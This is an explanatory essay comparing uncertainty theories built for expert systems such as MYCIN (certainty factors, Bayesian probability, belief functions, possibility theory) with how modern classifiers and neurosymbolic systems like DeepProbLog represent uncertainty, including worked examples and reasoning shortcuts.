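# Why uncertainty theories built for expert systems fit modern AI poorly

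## Expert systems and their theories of uncertainty

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field, such as the treatment of infections, by reasoning from rules and facts that human experts helped write down. Expert systems were among the first commercial successes of artificial intelligence, in the 1970s and 1980s. Most of their rules held only some of the time, so the builders had to choose how to represent uncertainty and calculate with it. Some used Bayesian probability, which dates from the eighteenth century. Others used newer theories, mainly the belief functions of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer and the possibility theory that grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's work on fuzzy sets.

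Unlike expert systems, today's AI systems learn from data, and many of them write open-ended text or carry out tasks. The older theories need a fixed list of possible answers, numerical judgements from an expert and, in some cases, evidence that arrives in separate pieces. A system that learns from data often has none of these. Looking first at the programs the theories served makes it easier to judge whether the theories fit modern AI poorly and which parts of them still work.

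### Rules with numbers attached

The standard example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and the choice of antibiotics. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, two of its makers, later edited a book about the project. Its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides an expert system into a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base consists mostly of if-then rules, such as "if there is evidence for A and B, then conclude that there is evidence for C." The engine chains these rules together. It can work forward from the data, starting with A, using one rule to get from A to B and another to get from B to C. MYCIN mostly worked backward. To find out about C, the engine looked for rules that concluded C, then for rules that concluded their premises, until it reached a question the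 physician could answer.

An earlier Stanford program, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of organic molecules with rules that allowed no exceptions. Medical rules could not be so strict. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the physicians who supplied MYCIN's first rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The team needed a way to record how strongly a finding suggests a conclusion, and a way to combine findings when several rules bore on the same conclusion. They tried probabilities first, then devised the certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 attached to a rule. Under one rule in *Details of the Consultation System*, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a factor of 0.8, that an unidentified organism that is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic belongs to a certain class of bacteria.

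A certainty factor measures a change in belief, and people often mistook it for the belief itself. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, tried to clear up the confusion (the paper dates from the mid-1980s; 2013 is the year it went online). Write p(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E, the prior, and p(H|E) for its probability afterwards, the posterior. The original definition was then:

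- CF(H, E) = (p(H|E) − p(H)) / (1 − p(H)) if E raises the probability of H;
- CF(H, E) = (p(H|E) − p(H)) / p(H) if E lowers it.

A factor of 0.8 thus means that the evidence removes 80% of the remaining doubt. When two rules with factors x and y bear on the same hypothesis, MYCIN combined them as follows:

- x + y − xy if both are positive;
- x + y + xy if both are negative;
- (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)) if they have opposite signs.

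The factors multiply along a chain of rules. In Heckerman's example, liking parties suggests that someone is an extrovert, with factor 0.8, and liking solo backpacking counts against it, with factor −0.5. A person who likes both gets a factor of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 for extroversion. If extroversion suggests social work with factor 0.4, the factor for social work is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The formula for opposite signs fixed a flaw in MYCIN's original method, which totalled the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately and subtracted the second total from the first. Under that method, a single contrary rule could cancel any number of supporting ones. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favour to 0.999, but one contrary rule at 0.8 then left 0.199, just under the threshold of 0.2 that a hypothesis had to pass. The new formula gives a value above 0.99 for the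 same evidence.

Heckerman found a fault that this repair did not touch: the definition and the combining formulas do not match. Suppose H starts at 0.4 and two findings have factors 0.7 and −0.5. Applying the definition to the favourable finding first gives 0.82 and then 0.41. Taking the unfavourable one first gives 0.2 and then 0.76. The same two findings cannot reasonably support both answers. Heckerman's remedy was to measure evidence symmetrically, which in the simplest version amounts to

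CF = (λ − 1) / (λ + 1),

where λ is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Factors then combine to (x + y) / (1 + xy), whatever the order. The result stays close to MYCIN's formula except where near-proof meets near-disproof. So certainty factors have a respectable reading in terms of probability, but it holds only if the findings are independent of one another once it is settled whether H is true. MYCIN's team had assumed this without saying so.

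None of this seems to have done patients much harm, at least on paper. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, who both worked on the project, reran ten meningitis cases with the certainty factors rounded to coarser and coarser scales. With five steps between 0 and 1, seven of the ten cases kept the same list of suspected organisms and all ten kept the same therapy. With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, nine lists changed, but the therapy changed in only three cases. Rounding had little effect on therapy partly because one drug covers many organisms and partly because MYCIN's chains of rules were short. The test is good evidence that the scheme was adequate for choosing antibiotics, but poor evidence that the numbers meant anything exact. MYCIN's makers conceded that a factor might reflect the strength of an association, the danger of overlooking an aggressive bacterium such as *Pseudomonas*,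 or the rule writer's doubts about the rule. Certainty factors nevertheless became the standard way of managing uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

### One patient, described in each theory

The rival theories are defined more exactly, and a small example shows how they differ. A patient has exactly one of three conditions, which are flu, a cold and an allergy. This list of mutually exclusive answers, which must include the true one, is called the frame of discernment and written Θ. A test supports "flu or cold" to degree 0.8 without favouring either. The remaining 0.2 is the chance that the test went wrong and its result is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

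**Bayesian probability** gives each answer a number of at least 0, and the numbers sum to 1. The probability of a set of answers is the sum over its members, so p(A) and p(not A) always add up to 1. In the Bayesian reading these numbers are degrees of belief, and Bayes' rule revises them when evidence comes in:

p(H|E) = p(E|H) × p(H) / p(E).

Bayes' rule needs a prior for each diagnosis and the probability of the test result under each. Suppose the three priors are equal, and the result is seven times as likely with flu or a cold as with an allergy. The posteriors are then about 0.467 for flu, 0.467 for a cold and 0.067 for an allergy. In a flu season, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same result gives posteriors of about 0.656, 0.328 and 0.016.

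**Belief functions** place weight on sets of answers. *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering* (Denœux, 2026) defines a mass function m as an assignment of weights to the subsets of the frame Θ, where the weights sum to 1 and the empty set gets 0. The weight m(A) supports A as a whole and need not be divided among its members. Sets with non-zero weight are called focal sets. For the patient, m({flu, cold}) = 0.8 and m(Θ) = 0.2. Denœux gives a similar example of a car whose sensor has detected either a pedestrian or a vehicle but has a 10% chance of malfunction. The pair gets 0.9 and the whole frame gets 0.1, which differs from giving 0.45 to each member of the pair.

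Two quantities follow from the masses:

- belief: Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all B contained in A;
- plausibility: Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all B that overlap A.

Belief in a claim is the total weight of the focal sets that imply it, and plausibility is the total weight of those compatible with it, so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). Neither focal set lies inside {flu}, so Bel(flu) = 0, but both contain flu, so Pl(flu) = 1. If every focal set has a single member, belief and plausibility are equal and form an ordinary probability. The theory also includes Dempster's rule, which combines mass functions from separate sources.

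**Possibility theory** starts from a grade π between 0 and 1 for each answer, where 1 means fully compatible with what is known and at least one answer has grade 1. The definitions are:

- possibility: Π(A) = the largest π among the members of A;
- necessity: N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

Flu and cold have possibility 1, and allergy has 0.2. The necessity of "flu or cold" is therefore 0.8, and the necessity of flu alone is 0. These values match the belief-function values because one focal set lies inside the other. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 2013), a 1980s paper with a later online date, shows how to convert possibility grades into masses. Each focal set contains the answers with at least a certain possibility grade, and its mass is that grade minus the next lower one. The masses are therefore 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for {flu, cold} and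 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for Θ. If a second test had put some weight on "cold or allergy", the focal sets would overlap without being nested, and possibility grades could no longer reproduce the masses exactly.

A **credal set** is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, derives one from lower bounds on probability by including every distribution p for which p(A) is at least the bound for A, for every event A. The patient's credal set contains all distributions that give flu and cold a total probability of at least 0.8. Its corners, in the order flu, cold, allergy, are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2). Here, the smallest and largest probabilities of an event across the set equal its belief and plausibility. Credal sets can express more than mass functions, since some systems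 of lower and upper probabilities correspond to no mass function.

| Claim | Belief, necessity, lowest probability | Plausibility, possibility, highest probability | One distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0 | 1 | 0.467 |
| Cold | 0 | 1 | 0.467 |
| Allergy | 0 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| Flu or cold | 0.8 | 1 | 0.933 |
| Flu or allergy | 0 | 1 | 0.533 |
| Cold or allergy | 0 | 1 | 0.533 |

Anyone who wants a single distribution has to split the 0.8 between flu and cold, and the 0.2 among all three. Equal shares give the last column, known as the pignistic probability. Another recipe is to take the most evenly spread distribution in the credal set, which is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The test result does not favour either recipe. (MYCIN's original definition happens to agree with the table: a factor of 0.8 for "flu or cold" lifts a prior of two thirds to 0.933.)

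### Is one distribution enough?

In the 1980s most AI researchers thought probability was impractical because it seemed to need too much data and computation. Simon Parsons recounts in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* that a group who felt their case for probability was not getting a fair hearing held the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 1985. The same year, *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that probability was all AI needed, and that the newer theories, including certainty factors and belief functions, were "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading".

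Cheeseman traced most objections to using probability to one mistake, the idea that a probability must be a frequency in a long run of trials. If it is a measure of someone's belief given particular evidence, it also applies to small samples and single cases. Cheeseman recommended the maximum-entropy distribution where the evidence leaves a probability open. This distribution spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow, so a six gets 1/6 for both a normal die and a die with an unknown bias. Critics objected that 1/6 implies too much knowledge about the biased die. Cheeseman answered that it describes a state of knowledge, and that many throws will probably change the number for the biased die but will not change it for the normal one. A second distribution, over the probabilities themselves, represents this difference. Lindley (1987) went further in *The Probability Approach to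 the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, with the challenge that probability could do anything the alternatives could do, and do it better.

Dubois and Prade wrote their paper partly as a reply. They first consider a horse race about which someone knows nothing. Let a be "horse 4 wins" and b "an even-numbered horse wins". A person equally ignorant about both would presumably give them the same probability. But a implies b, so the probability that some other even-numbered horse wins is p(b) − p(a) = 0, and a person who knows nothing about the race has ruled out every even-numbered horse except horse 4. A defender of probability will say that the person should list the horses first and then spread the probability over the list. Dubois and Prade accept this for games of chance, but they argue that people who build knowledge bases often cannot make the list, because the expert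 does not know all the alternatives or can describe them only in overlapping terms.

Cheeseman had anticipated a version of this problem, in which five meaningless "concepts" get 1/5 each, but if one of them turns out to be two, all six get 1/6. Cheeseman held that the arbitrariness disappears once the items stand for real possibilities, and that no theory can give a useful answer to an undefined problem. This argument is convincing for dice but harder to apply to diagnoses, because medicine has several equally real levels of detail. If "cold" is split into colds from two different viruses, equal shares lower the probability of flu from 0.467 to 0.317 without any new information about flu. Its belief and plausibility stay at 0 and 1. Denœux still uses this kind of example against equal shares in 2026. A Bayesian can avoid the problem by basing priors on medical knowledge instead of equal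 division, but someone has to have that knowledge. The alternatives also begin with a frame, Θ, and cannot give any weight to a disease that nobody included in it.

The other argument compares an entirely unfamiliar coin with one that has come up heads in half of a million throws. If uncertainty is expressed as a single probability, heads gets 0.5 for both coins. Belief functions give the unfamiliar coin a belief of 0 for heads and 0 for tails, and the tested coin 0.5 for each. Dubois and Prade think a program should distinguish the two cases, because more evidence can remove ignorance but generally not randomness, and because a program that explains its advice should be able to mention the difference.

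Cheeseman also relied on a theorem of Richard Cox, according to which any measure of reasonable belief that meets a few requirements is equivalent to probability. Dubois and Prade reply that Cox assumes his conclusion by requiring the number for a claim to determine the number for its negation. In the table above, flu and allergy both have belief 0, yet "not flu" has belief 0 and "not allergy" has 0.8. Someone who wants to record that difference has no reason to accept Cox's requirement. The reply shows that the theorem does not prove probability is the only option. It does not refute Cheeseman's practical proposal, because a distribution over probabilities can also distinguish the two coins, though somebody has to choose one more prior.

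A decade later Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, compared Bayesian probability, belief functions, possibility measures and a fourth theory, coherent lower previsions. A lower prevision is, roughly, the highest price a person is willing to pay for an uncertain reward, and an upper prevision the lowest price at which the person would sell it. The two may differ. Walley judged the theories by six criteria:

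- a clear interpretation of the numbers;
- the ability to express ignorance, conflict and imprecise judgements;
- justified rules for combining and updating;
- consistency among assessments and conclusions;
- assessments that a user can actually make;
- calculations that a computer can actually do.

MYCIN did well on the last two criteria, the practical ones, but badly on interpretation, rules and consistency. The Bayesian theory was strong on those three, weak on imprecision and assessment, and computable for some important kinds of model. Walley's main complaint was about the "dogma of precision", the assumption that a person always has one exact rate at which they would bet either for or against a claim. Most people have no such rate when asked for the probability that the first ball from an unfamiliar urn will be red. He concluded that all four theories are useful for special kinds of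 problem, but that only lower and upper previsions are general enough for the most common types of uncertainty. He had spent years developing that theory, and he said that the survey was not neutral. The criteria are still a fair list of what an uncertainty theory has to do, and a reader can accept them without accepting his ranking.

Meanwhile, probability had become much more practical. A belief network, which is unrelated to belief functions despite its name, is a graph whose links show which variables depend directly on which others, so an expert has to supply conditional probabilities only for those links. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, by Heckerman and Shortliffe, found that such networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors, which Shortliffe had helped to invent.

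### Probabilities that come from training

In all these schemes a person supplies the numbers, or at least the structure that they fit into. A modern classifier, such as a neural network that sorts patients into diagnoses, gets them by another route. The network calculates a score z for each answer on its list. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p(answer i) = exp(z_i) / the sum of exp(z_j) over all answers j.

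The network's scores of 1.946, 1.946 and 0 become probabilities of 0.467, 0.467 and 0.067. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many labelled examples so that the correct label receives a high probability. No expert states a prior or judges how strongly a symptom supports a disease. Like a Bayesian posterior, the output is a single probability distribution.

That distribution can arise in two different situations. The training data may have contained thousands of patients just like this one, half with flu and nearly half with colds, so that the symptoms do not separate the two. Or the patient may resemble nobody in the data, and the scores reflect little more than how the network happens to extrapolate. Uncertainty in the first case is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance or variability in the process itself, while in the second it is epistemic and comes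 from lack of knowledge about the process. Denœux describes a classifier's aleatoric uncertainty as high where the classes overlap and its epistemic uncertainty as high far from the data. Cuzzolin illustrates the distinction with roulette. A player at a fair wheel cannot predict the next number but knows how often each will come up. A player facing ten doors, each leading to a wheel with different odds, does not know which odds will apply. This is second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about which probability distribution is the right one. Dubois and Prade's two coins show the same difference in a person's uncertainty rather than a trained network's.

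A common test of a classifier's probabilities is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a network assigns a flu probability of 0.7 to each of a thousand patients, about 700 of them should turn out to have flu, and the same should hold for every other probability. Calibration is a property of groups, and a calibrated network can still be of little use. In a clinic where 30% of patients have flu, a program that assigns everyone a probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another. Calibration also doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a single case. A hospital can check calibration only on patients whose diagnosis it eventually learns, and the result applies to new patients only to the extent that they resemble those patients.

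## What each theory takes knowledge to be

Each theory assigns degrees of belief to claims and needs those claims in a particular form. Belief functions need a list of possibilities, called a frame of discernment. When a problem has several parts, the frame lists every combination, so three diagnoses and two test results make six entries. Bayesian probability needs a fixed set of variables and a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of their values. Possibilistic logic, the branch of possibility theory that works with sentences, needs formulas with weights. The weights rank possible worlds (complete descriptions of how things might be) from most to least normal. A network trained on data usually comes with only the list of labels it can output.

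### Variables and tables

In practice the expert specifies the joint distribution through a belief network, also called a Bayesian network. *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning* (Dubois and Prade, 1994) describes the usual method. The expert draws arrows from causes to effects, without cycles, and gives a prior for each variable with no incoming arrows. For every other variable, the expert gives a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. These numbers and the independence assumptions expressed by the graph determine the whole joint distribution.

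The textbook example is a burglar alarm. In the version in *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off the alarm. A neighbour, Mary, hears an alarm with probability 0.5 and calls if she hears it. The probability that she calls is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14. If the owner learns of an earthquake, this probability rises to 0.5.

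The earthquake changes the facts of the case but not the tables. Dubois and Prade count this as a strength, because news about one patient should not change a program's general medical knowledge. They also credit Bayesian networks with being able to withdraw a conclusion. In classical logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion, but in a Bayesian network the probability of flying can be high for a bird and very low for a bird that is also a penguin.

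They object that the recipe requires exactly as many numbers from the expert as it takes to fix one distribution, so the expert's answers cannot contradict each other, and the result depends on which questions the interviewer chose. Some ordinary knowledge also fits the arrows badly. "Most students are young" and "few young people are students" are both sensible rules, but being a student does not make anyone young. A single table for the two properties can satisfy both rules, but to fill it in, the expert has to supply figures that neither rule contains, such as the share of students in the population.

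### Belief in what?

Saffiotti (2013), in *Using Dempster-Shafer Theory in Knowledge Representation* (a 1990 paper with a later online date), made a more basic complaint about belief functions. He argued that they represent how strongly someone believes something, but are poorly suited to representing what that person believes. His four example sentences express different kinds of knowledge. "Elephants are mammals with four legs" describes a kind of animal, while "All of my friends like jazz music" states something that happens to be true of a group. "Normally, birds fly" allows for exceptions, and "smoke suggests fire" connects a sign with what it indicates.

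A belief-function model would most likely give all four the same form, a mass function on the combinations of two variables. For smoke and fire, it would assign some weight to the set of combinations that excludes smoke without fire, and the rest to the whole frame. It would treat the elephant sentence the same way. The result doesn't record that one friend who hates jazz would refute the second sentence, while a penguin would not refute the third. Saffiotti found "parents are humans that have at least one child" even harder to represent. A frame built from fixed variables has no general way to express "at least one", so the builder would have to list every possible child in advance.

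His solution was to leave the knowledge to a language designed for it and use belief functions only for the strength of belief. He called the combination a Belief Base. The user first picks a representation language, such as first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some". A meaning function then maps each sentence to the proposition it expresses, which can be the set of possible worlds where the sentence is true. Mass sits on these propositions, so two sentences with the same meaning share it. The user works with three operations:

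- **Empty** creates a base with all the mass on the set of all worlds. Only logical truths have any belief.
- **Tell** adds a sentence, with one degree of belief that it is true and another that it is false. Whatever is left over goes to the set of all worlds. Dempster's rule combines the new masses with the old ones by multiplying weights and intersecting sets, and it rescales the result if some intersections are empty.
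- **Ask** returns the belief in a sentence and the belief in its negation.

The jazz sentence here replaces the bare symbols in Saffiotti's first example. The user tells an empty knowledge base that all friends like jazz, with belief 0.8 that this is true and 0 that it is false. The user then tells it that Anna is a friend, with belief 0.6 for true and 0.3 for false. Each cell below shows the product of two weights, which is assigned to the intersection of two propositions.

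| | Anna is a friend (0.6) | Anna is not a friend (0.3) | No commitment (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All friends like jazz (0.8) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| No commitment (0.2) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

None of the intersections is empty, so no rescaling is needed. Anna likes jazz in every world of the top left cell. No other cell guarantees that she likes jazz, and none guarantees that she dislikes it. Ask therefore returns 0.48 for "Anna likes jazz" and 0 for its negation.

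MYCIN would also have multiplied 0.8 by 0.6, but in a Belief Base the multiplication follows from the logic, and the inference works in both directions. If the user is certain that Anna dislikes jazz and has no other information about her, Ask returns a belief of 0.8 that she is not a friend. A MYCIN rule from "friend" to "likes jazz" would contribute nothing in that case. The construction also works with richer languages, including one that can express what one person believes about another's beliefs. *A Hybrid Framework for Representing Uncertain Knowledge* (Saffiotti, 1990) extends it to other theories of uncertainty.

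Inference in both directions suits the jazz sentence but not every rule. *Representing Heuristic Knowledge in D-S Theory* (Liu, Hughes and McTear, 2013) considers the rule that a ringing smoke alarm means a fire, with strength 0.9. It argues that belief functions cannot represent this rule directly, and adds a table that gives each observation its own mass function. Ringing puts 0.9 on "fire" and 0.1 on "fire or no fire", while silence puts everything on "fire or no fire". If someone gives ringing a probability of 0.8, "fire" gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and "fire or no fire" gets the other 0.28. When all the mass in such a table is on single answers, it is a conditional probability table from a Bayesian network. The two theories therefore need nearly the same structure for one-way rules, although the belief-function table can leave part of a row undecided.

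Exceptions are harder to handle. Saffiotti starts with a rule, held as certain, that every bird flies unless it is exceptional. The user adds that nothing is exceptional, with 0.8 for true and 0.2 for false. Two birds, Tweety and Cippy, then each fly to degree 0.8. When Tweety turns out to be a penguin, in the paper Tweety certainly does not fly and Cippy still flies to degree 0.8. But by the paper's own definitions, Cippy's 0.8 should vanish, because one exceptional bird refutes "nothing is exceptional" and Dempster's rule discards the 0.8 given to that statement and rescales the rest. Cippy keeps the 0.8 only if the user makes a separate statement about each bird.

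The slip conflicts with a distinction that Saffiotti himself draws, between "I am 80% sure that birds fly" and "80% of birds fly". The first expresses doubt that all birds fly, and the second is a statistic that someone can be entirely sure of. Rules with exceptions are closer to the statistic. *Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (2013) reads "birds fly" as the claim that a large percentage of birds fly, and concludes that Tweety probably flies if, as far as anyone knows, Tweety is a randomly selected bird.

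### Ranking worlds to allow for exceptions

Possibilistic logic handles exceptions without needing the percentage. In the version that Lang, Dubois and Prade (2013), in *A Logic of Graded Possibility and Certainty Coping with Partial Inconsistency*, set out in 1991, a formula with weight α has a necessity of at least α. A world that violates the formula can therefore have a possibility of at most 1 − α. If a world violates several formulas, the lowest of these limits applies. Take three rules:

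- birds fly: 0.6;
- penguins are birds: 1;
- penguins do not fly: 0.9.

If we know only that Tweety is a bird, the worlds where Tweety does not fly have a possibility of at most 0.4, so "Tweety flies" has necessity 0.6. We then add, with weight 1, that Tweety is a penguin.

| World in which Tweety is a penguin | Rule that sets the limit | Highest possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird and flies | Penguins do not fly | 0.1 |
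| Tweety is a bird and does not fly | Birds fly | 0.4 |
| Tweety is not a bird | Penguins are birds | 0 |

No world reaches possibility 1, so the formulas contradict one another. The degree of conflict is 1 minus the highest possibility any world reaches, which is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A proof is as strong as its weakest premise, and a conclusion survives only if it has a proof stronger than the conflict. The proof that Tweety flies uses "birds fly" and has strength 0.6, which only equals the conflict, so it fails. "Tweety does not fly" survives at 0.9.

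The same mechanism also handles disagreement between experts. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the experts are fairly certain (0.8) that some hostages will go free and moderately certain (0.6) that Peter will win an election if they do. They are almost certain (0.9) that a scandal would cost Peter the election, but only weakly certain (0.3) that there will be one. The premises conflict only to degree 0.3, so the conclusion that Peter wins still holds, with certainty 0.6. In classical logic, four contradictory premises like these would imply every sentence.

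The penguin example works because "birds fly" has the lower weight. If both flying rules have weight 0.9, the conflict rises to 0.9 and neither conclusion can be drawn. Dempster's rule has a similar weakness. Dubois and Prade encode the rules as mass functions of equal strength and find equal belief that a penguin flies and that it doesn't, about 0.47 each if the strength is 0.9. They concede that possibilistic logic depends on the choice of weights, and ask where the weights should come from.

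They use an algorithm by Judea Pearl that works out the ranking from the rules themselves. A rule goes into the bottom layer if something could be an example of it without breaking any other rule. An ordinary flying bird is such an example for "birds fly". The penguin rules have no such example, because any penguin breaks at least one of the three rules, whether or not it flies. The penguin rules therefore go into a higher layer and take priority. The algorithm then repeats the test on the rules that remain. The expert has to state the rules but does not have to supply any numbers, which is an advantage over both Bayesian networks and Belief Bases.

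The method also discards rules that play no part in a conflict. Suppose the expert adds that birds have wings. This rule joins "birds fly" in the bottom layer, and when a penguin causes a conflict there, the method discards the entire layer. The program can no longer conclude that the penguin has wings, although nothing contradicts it. *Possibility and Necessity Functions over Non-classical Logics* (2013) calls this the "drowning effect". Researchers have proposed several repairs, but Dubois and Prade report that they take more computation and give wrong results in other examples.

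### Giving a neural network something to reason about

A neural network may classify penguins perfectly without containing the sentence "penguins are birds" anywhere that a person could find it, give it a weight or correct it. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) write in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that it is unclear how, or even whether, abstract concepts arise in neural networks. Neurosymbolic systems avoid this question by supplying the concepts from outside. A neural network recognises those concepts in the input, and written rules derive the answer from them.

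DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced, is a well-known example. It extends a language whose programs, like the burglar alarm above, consist of facts with probabilities and rules that connect them. The extension lets a neural network supply some of the probabilities. To add two handwritten digits, the programmer writes a rule that the sum is Z if the first image shows X, the second shows Y, and Z = X + Y. The programmer also declares that a network will assign a probability to each digit from 0 to 9 for each image. The program finds the probability of a sum by adding the probabilities of all the digit pairs that produce it.

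The training examples give only the sums, not the digits. A simpler game shows how the network can still learn. A player sees two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. Suppose the network gives heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and red has probability 0.5. The probability of winning is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. It rises 0.4 times as fast as the first coin's probability of heads, and 0.05 times as fast as the second coin's. After a win, the training algorithm uses these rates to adjust the network, although nobody has labelled either coin. In the digit task, the combined system learned faster than an ordinary network and reached higher accuracy. With a small change to the program, it could also add three-digit numbers after training on single digits.

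So the programmer supplies the propositions and the network supplies the degrees. The network may attach its degrees to the wrong propositions, even though this arrangement appears to give the older theories just what they need. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network can satisfy the rule perfectly while its "red light" output also responds to pedestrians. This kind of error, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut, stays hidden until someone adds a rule that treats the two differently, such as one letting the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

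Shortcuts are common, at least in tasks designed to permit them. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues trained a system on pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, with a label for whether the digits differed. All 20 training runs learned to predict the label. In 11 of them, the network classified every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, which fits the labels as well as the correct reading does.

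When the digits differ, a system that cannot tell the two readings apart should give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. Most neurosymbolic systems cannot do this, because they give each image its own distribution and multiply the two. If each distribution is split evenly between 0 and 1, all four pairs get 0.25, and the system no longer predicts the label. Training therefore pushes it to commit to one reading. A belief function could represent the uncertainty directly by putting a mass of 1 on the set {(0, 1), (1, 0)}. Van Krieken and colleagues tested a repair that comes close to this, giving the network one output for each pair and training it to share probability equally among the pairs that fit the label. This amounts to the pignistic probability of that mass function.

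A network with an output for every combination of concepts soon becomes too large. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) instead use a model that fills in the concepts gradually, so each new guess can depend on the earlier ones. They tested two variants on MNIST-Half, a digit-addition task whose training sums leave some digits ambiguous. Calibration error measures the gap between the probabilities a system gives the digits and how often those digits are correct, so lower is better.

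| | DeepProbLog | Diffusion, variant 1 | Diffusion, variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sums | 98.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Correct digits | 42.8% | 79.4% | 71.2% |
| Calibration error for digits | 69.4% | 37.9% | 4.6% |
| Correct sums, out-of-distribution data | 5.8% | 10.9% | 28.3% |

DeepProbLog gets nearly every sum right but misreads more than half of the digits with high confidence. The second diffusion variant is much better calibrated, but it also gets most of the out-of-distribution sums wrong. On a driving task with real dashcam images, the new method raised the score for recognising concepts from 10.4 to 18.5 out of 100, which is still low. Its score for choosing the right action was about 62, slightly below DeepProbLog's.

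More rules can help a network learn the right concepts. If the only training sums that contain a 2, a 3 or a 4 are 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, a network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get both sums right. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 rules this out, provided the network reads 0 correctly. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests this remedy by adding such sums to MNIST-Half one at a time. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the way "pedestrian or red light" stays the same when the two concepts are swapped. Symmetry cannot be the whole explanation, since the misreading of 2, 3 and 4 is not a simple exchange of labels. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines when symmetries do account for the wrong readings.

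The more direct remedy is to label the concepts. In *Π-NeSy*, Baaj and Marquis (2025) do this with a system that joins a neural network to possibilistic rules. The network learns from images labelled with the correct digit. The system converts the network's probabilities into possibilities, for example 0.9 and 0.1 into 1 and 0.1, and then applies the rules to them. Each rule has one weight for "if p then q" and another for "if not p then not q", and the system can learn both from data. Baaj and Marquis present this as an advantage over DeepProbLog, whose rules are always certain, but the advantage is limited because a DeepProbLog programmer can add an uncertain fact to a rule's conditions, as with Mary's 0.5 chance of hearing the alarm. Their system shows that possibilistic logic can work with a modern network once someone has chosen and labelled the concepts.

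People still do most of that preparation by hand. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) compares DeepProbLog with Scallop, a similar language that lets the programmer declare the network alongside the rules. In both, the user has to specify the concepts, the rules and the network that recognises each concept. Language models can now draft some of the rules, and *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (2025) cites robotics and planning systems in which language models write programs or constraints for a separate solver to run. But a well-drafted rule about pedestrians does not guarantee that the network's "pedestrian" output responds to pedestrians, and checking that requires images in which someone has marked them.

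## How many judgements each theory needs, and what computing with them costs

The examples of the patient with three possible diagnoses and the burglar alarm need only a few numbers. Larger problems need many more, and the number grows much faster in some theories than in others. In 1988 John Lemmer, who built AI systems for a company in New York State, counted how many numbers the theories need. His commentary appears in Clark, Baldwin and colleagues' *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, a collection of replies to a survey by Saffiotti.

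A probability distribution over ten mutually exclusive answers needs ten numbers (strictly nine, since they sum to 1). A belief function can give a separate value to every set of answers, and ten answers form 2^10 = 1,024 sets. The gap widens if the ten items are yes-or-no events that can occur together, such as ten symptoms. A probability distribution then needs 1,024 numbers, one for each combination, and a belief function needs 2^1,024, which is more than 10^308.

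No expert could supply either list. Lemmer pointed out that Bayesians could avoid this problem by asking for a few related probabilities and using assumptions to fill in the rest, but he knew of no general method for eliciting belief functions. Most published examples described the evidence and then gave a finished belief function, with no steps in between, and the theory needs a new belief function for every source of evidence. Asking the expert for a lowest and a highest probability for each answer does not help much. Ten answers give 20 limits, but a mass function on ten answers has 1,022 weights that can vary freely, so many mass functions usually fit the same limits, and for some sets of limits no mass function fits.

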